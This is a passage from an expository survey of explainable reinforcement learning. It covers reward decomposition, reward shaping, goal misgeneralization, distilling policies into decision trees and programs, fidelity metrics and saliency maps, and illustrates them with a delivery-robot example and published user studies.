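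Suppose the builders also cared about other things, so that right beats left by 3 on slips, 2 on crowds and 1 on wheel wear, but loses by 2 on time, 1.5 on battery and 0.2 on noise. Slips alone no longer outweigh the disadvantages, which total 3.7, but slips and crowds together do, with 5. Without crowds, the advantage drops to 3, and the smallest set of disadvantages that exceeds 3 is time and battery, with 3.5. The explanation therefore leaves out wheel wear and noise. If every reason is needed, the explanation is no shorter than the full list.

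### What training has to supply

The designers have to choose the parts of the reward before training, and the environment has to report each one separately at every step. The agent also needs an output for each combination of part and action. As *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) points out, this means designing both the agent and its reward function for the purpose.

The values of the parts also depend on the training rule. An older method called HRA updates each part as though the agent's next action will be the best one for that part alone. Suppose the robot is one step before the junction, where it will turn right. Ignoring the cost of that step, the correct values are 10 for delivery, −4 for time and 0 for slips, which add up to 6. HRA would also give 10 for delivery, but it would give −2 for time, because left is the quicker turn, and 0 for slips, because right is the safer one. These add up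 to 8, which the robot can't achieve because neither turn is both quicker and safer.

Juozapaitis and colleagues found this error in a small grid world with treasure, gold and cliffs. An agent trained with HRA stood directly below the treasure and walked into a wall until time ran out. Its reward parts showed why it didn't take the treasure, which would have ended the game, while any other move seemed to leave both the treasure and some gold still to collect. No single route could collect both.

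Another older method, based on a training algorithm called SARSA, learns the values of a policy that still takes random actions to explore. The trained agent stops exploring, but its values still reflect accidents caused by exploration. In the strategy game used in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), an agent trained this way predicted heavy penalties for damaging its own side, even when it was attacking enemies. But it appeared never to attack a friendly unit if it had another option.

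The remedy is to find the action with the highest total and update every part using that same action. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that, when the agent uses a table, each part then converges to its correct value for the best policy. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, although the errors fell to nearly zero in the grid world.

In an agent of this kind, the sum of the parts determines the action, so a decomposition shows the numbers the agent compared. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) extends the method to many actor-critic agents, in which one component chooses actions and another estimates how good they are. The link between the values and the action is weaker in these agents, because the values guide training but do not directly determine the action.

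If an explainer can query a finished policy, even a private one, and has a simulator and a list of the reward parts, it could get the correct value of each part by averaging many forward simulations. These values would show how much reward each turn earns, but not whether the policy had estimated any of them.

Some agents need no training to produce this kind of explanation. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) describes a program that schedules hospital nurses by minimizing penalties for broken rules. The penalty for understaffing a shift is 5 plus the number of missing nurses, and the penalty for ignoring a nurse's preference is 3. When a user questions an assignment, the explanation program looks at schedules without that assignment and uses the penalties to identify undesirable events, which it reports. The scheduler uses the penalties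 each time it makes a schedule, so they are its actual grounds for choosing.

### Predictors trained beside the agent

Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, leave the agent's design alone and train extra models beside it. Each of these influence predictors learns from the agent's experience but sees only one source of reward, such as a goal or a flight of stairs. In the simplest version, it learns the following quantity:

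U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′, a′)

Here r_c is the reward from source c, and the maximum is over the next action a′. The vertical bars remove the minus sign from penalties, so U_c measures only the strength of an influence. The explainer has to record separately whether the influence is good or bad.

To answer a why-question, the system simulates the agent's route and the one the user expected, averages each influence along both, and describes the differences in words. One explanation it gives is that the expected route passes through regions influenced by dangerous blue obstacles, and that the agent's route feels safer.

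Alabdulkarim and colleagues tested these explanations with 81 people, who predicted whether an agent in a grid would go up or down around a wall. The researchers rigged the first of three rounds so that everyone guessed wrong and had something to learn. The percentages below are for groups of about 20 people.

| What people saw after each round | Correct in both later rounds |
|---|---|
| Influence explanation | 85.7% |
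| Average Q-values of the two routes | 66.7% |
| Map of the agent's values | 63.2% |
| Only the route the agent took | 55.0% |

The influence explanations were significantly better than no explanation, but not significantly better than the other two kinds. People also rated them easier to understand than either alternative. Part of their advantage may come from naming the dangerous objects, which the other groups had to identify themselves.

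The formula has the same weakness as HRA. Because of the maximum, it calculates each predictor as though the agent will head straight for that source of reward. In the grid experiment, which used γ = 0.5, an obstacle with a penalty of 1 that the agent could hit on its third step has an influence of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, even if the policy always steers around it. The influence reflects how near the danger is, regardless of how likely the agent is to meet it. The agent also received more reward for reaching the goal in fewer steps, so it might choose a route because it is short while the explanation attributes the choice to safety.

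To check faithfulness, the researchers added the positive influences, subtracted the negative ones and used the result to predict the agent's actions. The predictions were right 72% of the time, and 83% of the time in places where at least one influence was strong. In a richer game with 15 predictors, they used a different training method based on the agent's own choices, and the combined influences differed from the agent's value estimates by about 3% on average over nine runs.

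### Do reward explanations help people?

Anderson and colleagues gave 124 people without AI training either reward bars, maps of the parts of the input that influenced the agent, both, or neither. After watching 14 decisions in the strategy game, participants described how the agent made its choices. Only the group given both explanations did significantly better than the group given neither. Participants who saw reward bars, with or without the maps, also did better as a group than those who didn't. All eight people who noticed the agent's excessive caution about hurting its own side had seen the bars.

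Participants' accuracy in predicting the agent's next action varied from one decision to another and didn't improve with practice. In three of the decisions, people with both explanations were the least accurate and people with neither were the most accurate. Some participants with both complained that they had too much information to sort through.

Later studies asked people to identify an agent's priorities, a task that suits reward bars. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) tested 127 people on a driving game and 159 on Pacman. Reward bars improved accuracy in both games, but didn't make people more confident or satisfied than video summaries of the agent's play did.

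This result warrants caution for two reasons. The agents were trained with HRA, so their bars may have been poor forecasts of the rewards they would earn. In Pacman, the researchers also decided which answers were correct partly by looking at the agents' Q-values, which the bars displayed. They did this because the reward function wasn't enough to determine the correct answers. An ordinary pill was worth 1 point and a blue ghost at least 20, yet an agent trained on these rewards concentrated on pills because the maze contained so many.

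Showing consequences alongside rewards seems to help. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) paired reward bars with videos of what happened after the agent's chosen action and after its second choice. In one study, 115 people each saw one of three kinds of explanation, and in another, 49 people saw all three.

| Explanation | Correct answers, first study | Correct answers, second study |
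|---|---|---|
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Outcome videos | 42% | 40% |
| Both | 64% | 63% |

In the second study, 57% of participants ranked the videos first, although people had scored lowest with them, and 53% ranked the combination last.

An agent's whole goal is harder to work out when the rewards have no names. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four Pacman agents, one rewarded for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life quickly. They then asked 100 people to match explanations to goals, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. With a forecast of the agent's rewards over the next 40 steps, people were right 34.9% of the time. Most of the improvement over guessing came from the agent trained to lose a life, which people identified 50.5%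 of the time. It was the only agent with negative rewards, so people could recognize it by the minus sign. With videos of the agent in similar situations during training, people were right 53.0% of the time. People were often overconfident, and with the reward forecasts, greater confidence didn't go with greater accuracy.

### One behaviour, several explanations

A reward explanation depends on how the designers wrote the reward function. Suppose the penalty for a slip is 10 because getting up takes the robot as long as ten steps. The designers could count this penalty under "time" instead of giving slips their own part of the reward. Time then comes to −5 on the left and −4 on the right, and the explanation becomes that the right corridor is quicker on average. The total reward at every step and the best policy are unchanged, but the explanation no longer mentions slipping.

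The builders could also replace the penalty of 10 per slip with a flat penalty of 3 for using the left corridor. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, note that moving reward between the possible results of an action doesn't change the best policy, as long as the average reward and the way the world responds stay the same. With either reward, the left corridor is worth 5 and the robot should go right. But if the floor dries out, a robot retrained with the slip penalty will learn to go left, while one retrained with the flat penalty will still go right.

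Reward shaping creates a similar problem. Designers often add small bonuses for progress, so that an agent doesn't have to stumble on the goal before it can learn anything. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a bonus doesn't change the best policy if it has this form:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ, called the potential, is any function that gives each state a number, with 0 for the states that end an episode. For the robot, let Φ be −3 times the number of steps to the customer by the shortest route. The potential is −6 at the junction. A step to the left raises it to −3, while a step to the right lowers it to −9, because the customer is now three steps away. With no discounting, the bonuses are:

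| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus at each step | 3, 3 | −3, 3, 3, 3 |
| Total bonus | 6 | 6 |
| Q-value without the bonus | 5 | 6 |
| Q-value with the bonus | 11 | 12 |

Turning right is still better for the robot by 1. But someone who sees only the bars for the right turn now finds a "progress" bar of 6, which is bigger than the bar for time. Septon and colleagues showed bars for only the chosen action in their Pacman study. A step-by-step forecast changes even more. The first step used to earn −1 in either direction, and now earns 2 on the left and −4 on the right. Comparing the two turns part by part avoids this problem if the comparison covers the whole trip, because the progress bars are then equal and cancel out. They don't cancel after two steps, when left has collected 6 in bonuses and right has collected nothing.

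Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that an agent can get the same effect without the bonus if its Q-values start from the potential instead of from zero. For a broad range of policies, the two agents' behaviour is indistinguishable throughout training, yet a decomposition would give only one of them a "progress" part. Ng and colleagues' form is also only one of the changes that preserve the best policies. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) works out the full set for a given task, and this set also limits what an observer can infer about a reward from behaviour.

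Bonuses of other kinds can change what the agent should do. Suppose the robot gets a bonus of 3 for every step towards the customer and loses nothing extra for a step away. It can then step into the right corridor and back. Each round trip loses 2 for the steps and gains 3 from the bonus, so the robot gets the most reward by pacing back and forth for as long as it can.

Juozapaitis and colleagues trained an agent to land a spacecraft, with rewards for landing safely and bonuses for things like low speed and closeness to the landing pad. They expected the danger of crashing to dominate its decisions near the ground, but found that the bonuses did. The bonuses would have cancelled out in these comparisons if they had Ng and colleagues' form and the network had estimated them exactly. So either the bonuses had some other form or the network had estimated them badly, and the designers would want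 to know about either problem.

### When the reward is also a network

Designers often can't write down what they want, so they train a network to score behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of outputs, and a reward network learns to give the preferred one a higher score. An agent then trains to earn high scores. The reward network usually produces a single number, so there are no named parts to compare. Explaining the agent by its reward also means explaining this second network.

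Jenner and Gleave search for a shaping potential that turns a complicated reward into an equivalent but simpler one, for example one that is zero almost everywhere. The method requires only query access to the reward function. In a 10 × 10 grid, it recovered a plain reward for reaching the goal from versions that shaping had made unreadable. Rewards learned from comparisons remained noisy and hard to read. Shaping alone can't account for the leftover noise, so the noise probably reflects real errors in the learned reward.

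*Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) tries to trace a response's high score to the human comparisons used to train the reward network. It represents the response by its features, the list of numbers the network computes from it, and searches for comparisons whose features combine to match the response's. This could show a developer which human judgements encouraged an unwanted answer. However, several combinations may match equally well, so the examples it finds aren't necessarily the only explanation.

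### When the agent learns something else

Even a correct reward function with clearly named parts may not describe what the agent ends up pursuing. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) demonstrates this with CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent earns its reward by reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents still dodged obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. This failure is called goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its skills in new situations but uses them to pursue a goal that matched the reward only during training.

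The reward in CoinRun was correct. The explanation "It runs right because it is rewarded for the coin" accurately describes how training produced the behaviour, but it leads to the wrong prediction once the coin is moved. Agents ignored the coin less often when the researchers had placed it at random in a small share of the training levels.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that an agent can learn the wrong goal even when training comes close to maximizing its average reward, because the situations that would expose the mistake may be too rare to affect the average much. Training can instead focus on the situations where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. In grid worlds, this made agents more likely to learn the intended goal, but it didn't always work.

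A reward explanation therefore describes what the agent was trained to pursue, which may differ from what it learned to pursue. Learned reward parts can't show whether the two differ, because they come from the same training. Suppose the left corridor was the wet one at every junction the robot trained on. The output labelled "slips" could depend on the floor or only on the direction of the turn, and its values during training would be the same either way. At a new junction where only the right corridor is wet, the robot will go left if the output depends on the floor. If the output depends on direction, the robot will go right and may slip, but its reward bars will still show avoiding slips as the reason.

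## Is a readable policy an explanation?

Reward bars can't show whether the robot responds to the wet floor or only to the direction of the turn, but a readable policy can. Suppose the policy is to go right if the left floor is wet and otherwise go left. Anyone who reads it can predict that the robot will go left at a junction where only the right corridor is wet.

Researchers often write such policies as decision trees. The reader starts at the top, compares one input with a threshold, follows the matching branch, and repeats until reaching a leaf, which holds an action. The robot's rule is a tree with one test and two leaves.

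How much a decision tree explains depends on whether it controls the robot. If it does, the policy is readable by design, and the tests in the tree produced the action. If the tree is only a surrogate for a neural network that controls the robot, it may be wrong about the network. Training a simpler model to imitate a network is called distillation. If the owner installs a distilled tree in place of the network, the tree becomes the policy.

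### Distilling a tree from a network

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced a distillation method called VIPER. It works in rounds:

1. Run the network and record the states it visits. In later rounds, run the latest tree instead.
2. Label each state with the action the network would take there, and add it to the data from earlier rounds.
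3. Weight each state by how costly a wrong action could be.
4. Draw a training set from the data, choosing states in proportion to their weights, and fit a new tree to it.
5. After the last round, keep the tree that performs best.

The method runs the tree because the tree's mistakes take it to places the network never goes. If the network always keeps to the middle of the corridor, its runs contain no examples of how to get away from a wall. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) found that, on simple control tasks and simulated robots, imitation worked less well when the training data came only from the network's own runs.

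The weight in step 3 is

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

Here V(s) is the total future reward the network expects from state s, and the minimum is the Q-value of the worst action there. At the robot's junction, the weight is 6 − 5 = 1. At the top of a staircase, where a wrong move would reduce the expected reward by 50, the weight is 50. The staircase is therefore 50 times as likely to enter the training set, which makes the tree more likely to learn the right action there.

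| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Running robot (half-cheetah) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The first three scores are the highest possible. Without the weights, the same kind of imitation needed a tree of 7,967 nodes to get a perfect score at Atari Pong. The Pong tree received seven numbers, including the ball's position and speed, which other software had extracted from the screen image.

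VIPER requires query access to the network, an environment in which to run the tree, and the network's Q-values, or the logarithms of its action probabilities if it has no Q-values. A surrogate fitted only to observed behaviour is built without any of these.

Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because a computer can prove things about them. Their 31-node tree for simplified Pong had played perfectly in tests, but they used a proof program and found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. They added a check at the top of the tree to choose a safer action in that case, then proved that the repaired tree never loses. The original network didn't have this fault, so someone who had read the tree to learn about the network would have drawn a false conclusion.

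### Programs, and trees without a teacher

A policy can also be a short computer program. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) searches for programs that drive a simulated racing car. People first write a sketch, which limits the form a program can take. The sketch for this task allows programs that switch between standard controllers, each of which moves a sensor reading towards a target. The search starts from a program that resembles a trained network, tries similar programs, and keeps the one whose actions are closest to the network's. It then drives a lap with that program, computes the action the network would have taken at each point, and adds those actions to the data used to compare programs. These steps repeat until the reward no longer improves.

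One of the resulting programs controls acceleration using only two of the car's 29 sensors. The program aims for an engine speed of 0.44 on the sensor's scale if the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track, and 0.40 if it isn't. Without a sketch, or without the extra laps, the search found no program within its 12-hour limit that could complete a lap.

The program drove more slowly than the network. Its laps took 62 seconds on one track, against 54 for the network, and 2 minutes 39 seconds on another, against 1 minute 50. It also steered much more smoothly. These differences don't matter if the program drives the car, but they make the program a poor description of how the network drives.

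Other methods train a tree by reinforcement learning, with no network to imitate. *Conservative Q-Improvement* (Roth, Topin and colleagues, 2019) starts with a small tree and adds a test only when that would raise the expected reward by enough. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) introduces SYMPOL, which trains a tree with the same algorithm as many neural-network policies. A yes-or-no test has no slope, so the algorithm can't calculate which way to move the test's threshold. SYMPOL therefore keeps the yes-or-no tests when the tree acts, but treats each one as a smooth curve when calculating how to adjust the tree. A neural network estimates expected future reward during training, but the finished tree runs without it.

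The trees had about 50 nodes on average. Marton and colleagues compared them with ordinary networks and with distilled trees, which averaged 292 nodes. Higher scores are better:

| Task | SYMPOL tree | Distilled tree | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 476 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −80 | −75 | −72 |
| Mountain car | 94 | 96 | 95 |
| Pendulum | −323 | −854 | −191 |
| LunarLander | −57 | −150 | 241 |

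Reading a policy can also reveal what an agent has failed to learn. In a small grid game called DistShift, the agent has to avoid lava and reach a goal, which was always in the top right corner during training. The SYMPOL tree solved the game every time, but its tests showed that the agent had only learned to follow the wall and not to step into lava. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. After they retrained it with random positions, the new tree included tests for recognizing the goal.

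This is the same kind of failure as in CoinRun, where the agents ran past the coin. Neural networks made the same mistake in DistShift, but discovering it in a network would require designing the right test. However, the game's designers built DistShift to provoke this mistake, so the researchers knew what to look for in the tree.

### Does readability cost performance?

Many researchers expect a readable policy to perform worse than a network. The racing times and the LunarLander scores support this. A SYMPOL tree scored −57 on LunarLander, far below the 200 that counts as solving it. The half-cheetah tree kept 96% of the network's score, but it needed almost 10,000 nodes, which is too many to read in practice.

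The Pong and cart-pole results suggest the opposite. SYMPOL trees even beat the network in a harder grid game with lava, scoring 0.95 against 0.76. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) simplifies distilled trees by making small edits and rerunning the policy after each one to measure its score. It reports that the simpler trees still perform well on control tasks and simulated robots.

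Kohler and colleagues made the broadest comparison, distilling networks into about 40,000 simpler policies, including trees, weighted sums of the inputs and very small neural networks. To compare such different policies, they rewrote each one as a plain Python program that performs one operation at a time. They used the time the program took to choose an action as a proxy for the effort of working out one decision by hand, and its size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy.

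No type of policy gave the best balance of simplicity and reward on every task. A tree did best on Pong and a small neural network on LunarLander. On LunarLander, policies could become simpler up to a point without losing reward, and only fairly simple policies solved Pong. None of the simpler policies solved Seaquest, a submarine game in which policies received 180 inputs, compared with 20 in Pong. The number of inputs was the best predictor of how simple a good policy could be. The study had no human participants, so its results concern the policies' size and speed, not how well people understand them.

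A failure to find a good readable policy doesn't prove that none exists. On cart-pole, Bastani and colleagues tried an older method that trains a tree directly. After 200,000 practice runs, it scored only 104 out of 200, although VIPER had found a three-node tree with a perfect score. They argue that networks often do better because they are easier to train, not because they can represent better policies. Seaquest may have a good small policy that nobody has found, but that is little help to someone who needs to explain a Seaquest agent today.

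Some researchers go further and argue that readable policies cope better with new situations. When Verma and colleagues tested their racing programs and neural networks on four unfamiliar tracks, the programs finished on all four and the networks crashed on all four. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the programs succeeded because they drove more slowly, so they trained new networks with a reward that put less weight on speed. Of the 13 networks that learned to complete the first training track, 76% finished one of its two unfamiliar tracks and 69% finished the other. All four networks that learned the second training track finished both of its unfamiliar tracks. The new reward had a drawback, since many networks never learned to complete their training track, but those that did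 show that a policy doesn't have to be readable to drive on new tracks.

How much a designer gives up to make a policy readable therefore depends on the task. It can be almost nothing when a few meaningful numbers describe the situation, but when there are many inputs, a readable policy either performs worse or has to be larger.

### What agreement scores hide

The usual measure of a surrogate is agreement, also called fidelity, which is the share of states in which it chooses the same action as the network. A surrogate with 95% agreement sounds accurate. But an agent makes many decisions in a row. If disagreements are independent, the chance of getting through 100 steps without one is

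0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006

About 0.6% of runs would match the network at every step, and the average run would contain five disagreements. Agreement would have to reach 99.3% for half of all 100-step runs to match.

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) reports 97.9% agreement for decision trees that imitate a team of drones. By the same calculation, about 12% of 100-step runs would match at every step. Real disagreements tend to cluster, since one that takes the agent somewhere unfamiliar may lead to several more. Clustering changes these figures. If every disagreement falls in one run out of twenty, for example, the other nineteen match completely.

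Agreement also counts every state equally. Suppose the robot makes 100 decisions on each trip, and 95 of them are to go forward. A surrogate that always goes forward has 95% agreement but never turns a corner. Real tasks can be almost as lopsided. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), a single leaf of a 199-node tree covers 89.6% of the samples.

Bastani and colleagues built an extreme example to justify their weights. An agent moves along a row of states. It can earn a large reward by going left and then moving down at one particular state, or a slightly smaller one by going right to the end. The network goes left and then down. A policy that always goes left disagrees with the network in only one state but earns nothing because it never moves down, while one that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere and earns nearly the full reward.

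The example shows why VIPER's weights produce trees that are good replacements for a network, but those trees may not explain the network well. "Always go right" earns a high reward but describes the network's behavior very poorly. The weights also lead the tree to neglect decisions that hardly affect the reward, and people may ask about those decisions. If the robot has a harmless habit of driving close to the left wall, the weights do little to make the tree reproduce it.

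Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, found a similar mismatch between agreement and reward when they distilled a LunarLander network in two ways. A tree agreed with the network in 78.0% of states and earned 45.6% of its reward. A logistic regression, which scores each action by a weighted sum of the inputs, agreed in 73.0% of states and earned 198.4% of the network's reward. Qian and colleagues therefore treat reward as the main measure. Reward is a sensible measure for choosing a replacement, but a surrogate that earns twice as much as the network can't explain why the network earns so little.

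Equal rewards don't show that a readable policy explains the network either. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), a distilled tree completed all 50 of its test runs, as the network did in its own tests. But the network applied force smoothly, while the tree switched rapidly between pushing one way and the other. An engineer who used the tree to find out why a motor controlled by the network was wearing out could wrongly blame rapid switching.

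Even perfect agreement can mislead if the test states are too similar. In Ms. Pac-Man, one of Qian and colleagues' networks took the same action in all 173,506 recorded states. Its distilled tree is a single leaf, "always take action 8", which agrees with the network in 100% of those states but doesn't show whether the network would act differently in others. Similarly, if the delivery robot has only seen wet left corridors, its distilled tree would be the single leaf "go right", even if the network would turn left on seeing a dry floor. An explainer with query access can check this by giving the network an invented junction with a dry left corridor.

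As a precaution, *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) withholds an explanation whenever the surrogate gets the action wrong. This removes the obvious errors, but a tree can still choose the same action as the network for a different reason.

Surrogates are more reliable for claims about overall behaviour, because we can check those claims against the network. Farooq and Iqbal used their trees to calculate probabilities such as the risk of a collision between drones, which came to 0.3%. When they simulated the original networks many times, the probabilities differed from the trees' by less than 0.6 percentage points. This supports the calculated risk, but it doesn't show that a tree gives the right reason for any particular turn.

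### What a rule leaves out

Suppose the tree itself controls the robot, so there is no network to misrepresent. The rule "If the left floor is wet, go right; otherwise, go left" is then a faithful answer to "why right rather than left?" The path through the tree gives both the cause, that the left floor was wet, and the counterfactual, that the robot would have gone left if the floor had been dry.

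But the rule specifies only when the robot turns right, not what the turn is for. Readers are likely to assume that the robot is trying not to slip, because they know wet floors are slippery. The builders might have penalized the robot for leaving tracks on freshly mopped floors, and training could have produced the same rule. Fitting tyres with better grip would make the rule out of date if its purpose was to prevent slipping, but not if its purpose was to keep the floor clean. Telling these purposes apart requires the reward function and a model of what happens on a wet floor.

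The racing program has the same gap. A reader can easily see that the car aims for a lower engine speed when it is away from the middle of the track. Nothing in the program explains why the targets are 0.44 and 0.40, or why it multiplies one term by 48.79. The search chose these numbers because they made the program behave like the network.

A tree's size limits what people can learn from it, even when every test is clear. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) calls a model "simulatable" if a person can contemplate all of it at once, and only small trees qualify. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) found in a study of 231 people that both trees and programs helped people predict an agent's decisions better than a text description did, and that trees helped more than programs.

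Larger trees can still explain single actions. At 15 levels deep, Farooq and Iqbal's trees have about 1,800 tests and 1,800 leaves per drone. A reader can find out why a drone turned by following at most 15 tests, which takes a minute or two, but learning how the drone behaves in general would require reading about 1,800 such paths and noticing what they have in common. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the same objection to VIPER's larger trees, that one can always list the rules behind an action but a person can't realistically carry out the tree's computations.

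The tests also have to be about something people recognize. Farooq and Iqbal's trees agreed with the networks in only 78.2% of cases when the trees used the drones' raw observations. Agreement rose to 97.9% when the researchers supplied 50 features, such as the distance to the nearest target. These features also made the tests easier to understand. But the researchers chose them, so a test on "distance to the nearest target" doesn't show that the network calculates that distance.

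Qian and colleagues' trees for Atari games have the opposite problem. A neural network reduces each image to 16 numbers, which the tree then tests. In Ms. Pac-Man, one path leads to action 7 when feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08. The network chose action 7 in 99.7% of the 76,141 recorded states that follow this path. The trees also matched the scores of two of the three networks almost exactly.

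Qian and colleagues used a language model to put the path into plain English. The resulting explanation was that the agent took action 7 because feature 13 exceeded its threshold, but nobody knows what feature 13 is. They acknowledge that the features have no clear meaning and hope to find ways to give them understandable names. Until then, a reader can follow every step of the tree without learning whether Ms. Pac-Man is running from a ghost or heading for a pellet. The neural network still does most of the image interpretation.

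## Why is a deep network hard to explain even when it is open to inspection?

If the owner hands over every weight in a network, the explainer can compute exactly what the policy will do with any input and record every intermediate number. But a modest network that plays Atari video games from an 80 × 80 grey image has about 1.1 million weights, nearly all of them in the layer that carries its memory from one frame to the next. A weight of 0.37 between two units means nothing by itself, because its effect depends on what the other weights do with the same signal. Distilling the network into a decision tree avoids the problem of reading the network itself by giving the explainer tests that are meaningful on their own, such as "is the left floor wet?"

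Researchers therefore usually change something in the input or inside the network and measure the effect on the output, rather than reading weights one at a time.

### Blurring the image

The network with 1.1 million weights comes from Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*. To find out which parts of the screen affect its choices, they make a saliency map, a copy of the image in which brighter regions have more influence on the output. The steps are:

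1. Give the network the current frame and record its raw score for each action, before it turns the scores into probabilities.
2. Blur a small round region of the frame, leave the earlier frames alone, and record the scores again.
3. Compute the region's saliency, S, from the changes in the scores.
4. Repeat this at every fifth pixel across and down, which takes 256 blurred copies of each frame.

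The formula in step 3 is

S = ½ Σ (z_a − z′_a)²

Here z_a is the score for action a before the blur, z′_a is the score after it, and the sum is over all actions. The network also estimates its future reward, and a second map shows which regions affect that estimate.

Blurring part of an image removes information while adding little. Blurring the ball in Pong makes its position less certain, whereas a grey square would add new edges. Blurring requires only query access, as long as the owner releases the scores as well as the action. With open access, one can instead calculate how the output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. This is faster, but Greydanus and colleagues found the resulting maps hard to interpret.

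The researchers tested their method in a case where they knew the right answer. They trained some networks on screens where hint pixels at the top revealed an expert agent's next move, and others on screens with random pixels in the same place. Both kinds played at least as well as the human baseline, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching. The maps showed a clear difference in all three games. Of 31 students who watched one agent of each kind play Breakout, 48% thought the agent with the hints had the more robust strategy. After they saw the maps, 26% did.

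Usually nobody knows the right explanation for an agent's action. The Pong agent won more than 95% of its games, often with a shot that its computer opponent couldn't return. After watching ordinary video, the researchers thought it was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming at the top. But while the agent lined up the shot, the saliency map was bright around its own paddle and almost nowhere else, not even at the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a fixed series of moves, which worked because the game always responded in the same way. This is plausible, but the map doesn't establish it. A better test would be to make the opponent slightly unpredictable and see whether the agent still wins.

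### Testing what people infer from the maps

Such tests are rare. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found 11 that made a total of 46 claims about agents based on saliency maps. All 46 took a bright region to be what the agent was focusing on. Forty also used the map and the agent's behaviour to infer what the network had learned. Only three came with any additional evidence, which in one case was more saliency maps. Some claims were impossible to refute, such as one that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy.

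Blurring part of the screen also changes the image but not the state of the game. No arrangement of ball and bricks produces a partly blurred screen, so the network may never have had to respond sensibly to one. Claims about tunnels and enemies concern the game itself, so Atrey and colleagues edited the game rather than the image. They used ToyBox, a version of several Atari games that lets researchers move objects and then redraws the screen correctly. They trained an agent for each of two games, made maps with three methods, and tested three claims.

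The first claim was that an agent had learned to aim at tunnels in Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. Strong agents often dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball gets behind it and breaks many bricks in a row. The tunnel was bright on the map, which suggested that the agent was aiming at it. If so, the brightness should follow the tunnel when it moves. But the tunnel became less bright when the researchers shifted the bricks to the left, and brighter when they shifted them to the right. Reflecting the bricks, ball and paddle didn't produce a reflected map either. The claim therefore doesn't hold for tunnels in general. The agent might still aim at tunnels on the side where it usually digs them, and the test can't rule this out because it measured brightness, not where the ball went.

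In saliency maps of an agent playing Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's figure. One explanation is that the agent used the score to keep its place in a memorized route. Researchers falsified the display in four ways: resetting it to 0 periodically, showing random numbers, freezing it, and counting down from 3,000. Each change affected how much reward the agent collected, typically because it died early. Yet the brightness of the score followed nearly its usual pattern in each case. Changes in reward and changes in brightness were only weakly correlated (0.04 to 0.27).

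This result partly supports the maps, because the display affected the agent's play, as the brightness suggested. But it undermines the further claim about how the agent used the score, because the maps looked much the same whether the agent played well or badly.

The third claim was that the agent had learned to spot nearby enemies, which seemed to be brighter on the saliency map than distant ones. Over 1,000 frames, brightness was barely related to distance. For one of the five enemies, the recording showed a weak correlation in the expected direction (−0.28), but this almost disappeared when the researchers moved the enemy themselves (−0.03). Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses, which people then need to test by other means.

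### Which output should the map explain?

The formula for S can also mislead. Suppose the delivery robot's network outputs Q-values of 5 for left and 6 for right. Blurring the wet floor hides the danger and raises Q(left) to 8. Blurring a sign that shows the customer is nearby lowers both values by 3.

| Region blurred | Q(left) | Q(right) | S | Robot turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 6 | 0 | Right |
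| Wet floor | 8 | 6 | 4.5 | Left |
| Customer's sign | 2 | 3 | 9 | Right |

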